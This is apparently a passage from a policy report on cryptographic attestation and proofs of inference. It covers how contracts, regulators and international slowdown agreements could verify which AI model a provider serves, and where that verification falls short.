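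Procurement can start at once, and a contract doesn't need many proofs to discourage cheating. Suppose that a customer sends a million requests a month and the provider would save half a cent on each one it gave to a cheaper model. If it did this for a share $q$ of the requests, it would save $5{,}000q$ dollars. The contract lets the customer pick one answer at random each month, after receiving it, and demand a proof. The provider fails with probability $q$ and then pays a penalty $F$. Cheating loses money on average if

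$$qF > 5{,}000q$$

so any penalty above $5,000 is enough, whatever share the provider substitutes. With 60 proofs a month, a provider that substituted 5% of the answers would save $250 and get caught about 95% of the time, so a penalty of about $262 would cancel the gain. Without attestation, if the chance of discovery were only 1%, the penalty for substituting every answer would have to exceed $500,000. The contract must treat a missing proof as a failed one, and honest proofs must almost never fail.

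Standards would make it easier to write and check contract terms that require attestation. A contract could use either of two existing proposals, the AEX format for receipts or OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. A small customer can't negotiate its own terms with a large laboratory, but it would benefit if a bank or a government department had already insisted on a common format.

Regulators could require more than customers could. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is helping regulators who allow only approved models. Enter.co adds that the regulator wouldn't need to see the weights or the hardware. However, each proof covers only one answer, so a provider could prove the answers that came from approved models and leave out the rest. To show that it serves only approved models, the provider would have to submit to random audits of its complete list of answers.

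AI Central objects that mandatory audits and similar duties favour large companies, which can afford the legal and compliance staff. A law requiring mathematical proofs would have this problem, because a small host would struggle to build or run a prover. A signed receipt with a hash of the weights would be much easier to provide, especially for hosts of open models, whose weights anyone can hash. Legislators could require signed receipts from every provider, and proofs or hardware certificates only for the most capable closed models.

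### Agreements between states and laboratories

Governments and AI companies are also interested in using attestation to check on one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to "pace" AI, meaning to slow the development of the most capable models until safety research catches up. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), Anthropic says that proofs of inference could become one of several tools for verifying that developers comply with pacing.

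AViD Workshop 2026 notes that a company or country has little reason to slow AI development alone while its rivals race ahead, so each would want credible evidence that the others had limited their riskiest work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend speeding up the development of verification technology for agreements between parties that don't trust each other. They aren't sure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, and they looked for measures that are cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear. Proof of which model is running fits that description better than most verification technology, because ordinary customers would benefit from it too.

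Proofs about served answers could help a regulator work out how a company uses its computing capacity. According to Infobae, Anthropic says auditors might check commitments to devote a certain amount of capacity to a particular purpose. If a data centre could generate a trillion tokens a day and its operator proves that it generated 800 billion, at least 80% of its capacity seems to have gone to customers, leaving at most 20% for training new models.

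This reasoning has two serious gaps. A proof of inference shows that a computation took place, but not on which machine. The operator could generate the answers in another building, present the proofs as the work of the declared data centre, and use the declared chips for training. The operator might also have chips that the other side doesn't know about, and no number of proofs of declared work can rule out undeclared work.

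Attested hardware can tie a computation to a particular chip, but AViD Workshop 2026 warns that certificates from inside a data centre that a hostile state controls are probably not enough by themselves. The report describes several additions:

- Sensors could record a data centre's power consumption and other physical signals. They give only a rough picture, which reduces the risk of leaking commercial secrets, but the extra signals still make prohibited activity harder to hide.
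- An inspector could use the chips' memory to limit what they do. If a chip has to keep its memory full of random data and return any part of it on request, it has little room left for a model.
- Proofs could cover training as well as inference. Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in a training run.

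Even a perfect proof about one training run wouldn't rule out a second, secret run, so an agreement would still need an independent count of the chips.

Anthropic says it slowed down by moving the start of its next large training run from November 2026 to January 2027. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Proof of which model produced Claude's answers wouldn't settle the matter, because a model that hasn't been trained yet can't produce any answers.

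A model commitment could help a little more with another Anthropic promise, to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. If Anthropic published a commitment on the day training ended, that would prove the weights existed by then, and Anthropic couldn't later claim an earlier start to the waiting period. The commitment couldn't show that nobody used the model during those 14 days. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and cryptography can't determine which work qualifies. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides this.

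An agreement between laboratories also has to be lawful. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The analysis also lists trade secrets and the allocation of liability among the risks. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the risk to trade secrets, since a company could show that it had complied without giving its weights to a rival, but they wouldn't remove the antitrust risk.

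Evaluators inside the companies could check much that proofs can't show. The first step in Amodei's plan gives independent organisations such as METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, continuing access to a company's internal systems and training processes. They could see when a training run started and ask what a new model was doing during its first two weeks. Outsiders would have to trust these evaluators, who might miss something or depend too much on the company's goodwill. An evaluator could also watch the company compute a model's commitment and confirm that the commitment belonged to the model the evaluator had tested. Customers could then check later answers against that commitment without trusting the company's word about which model the commitment described.
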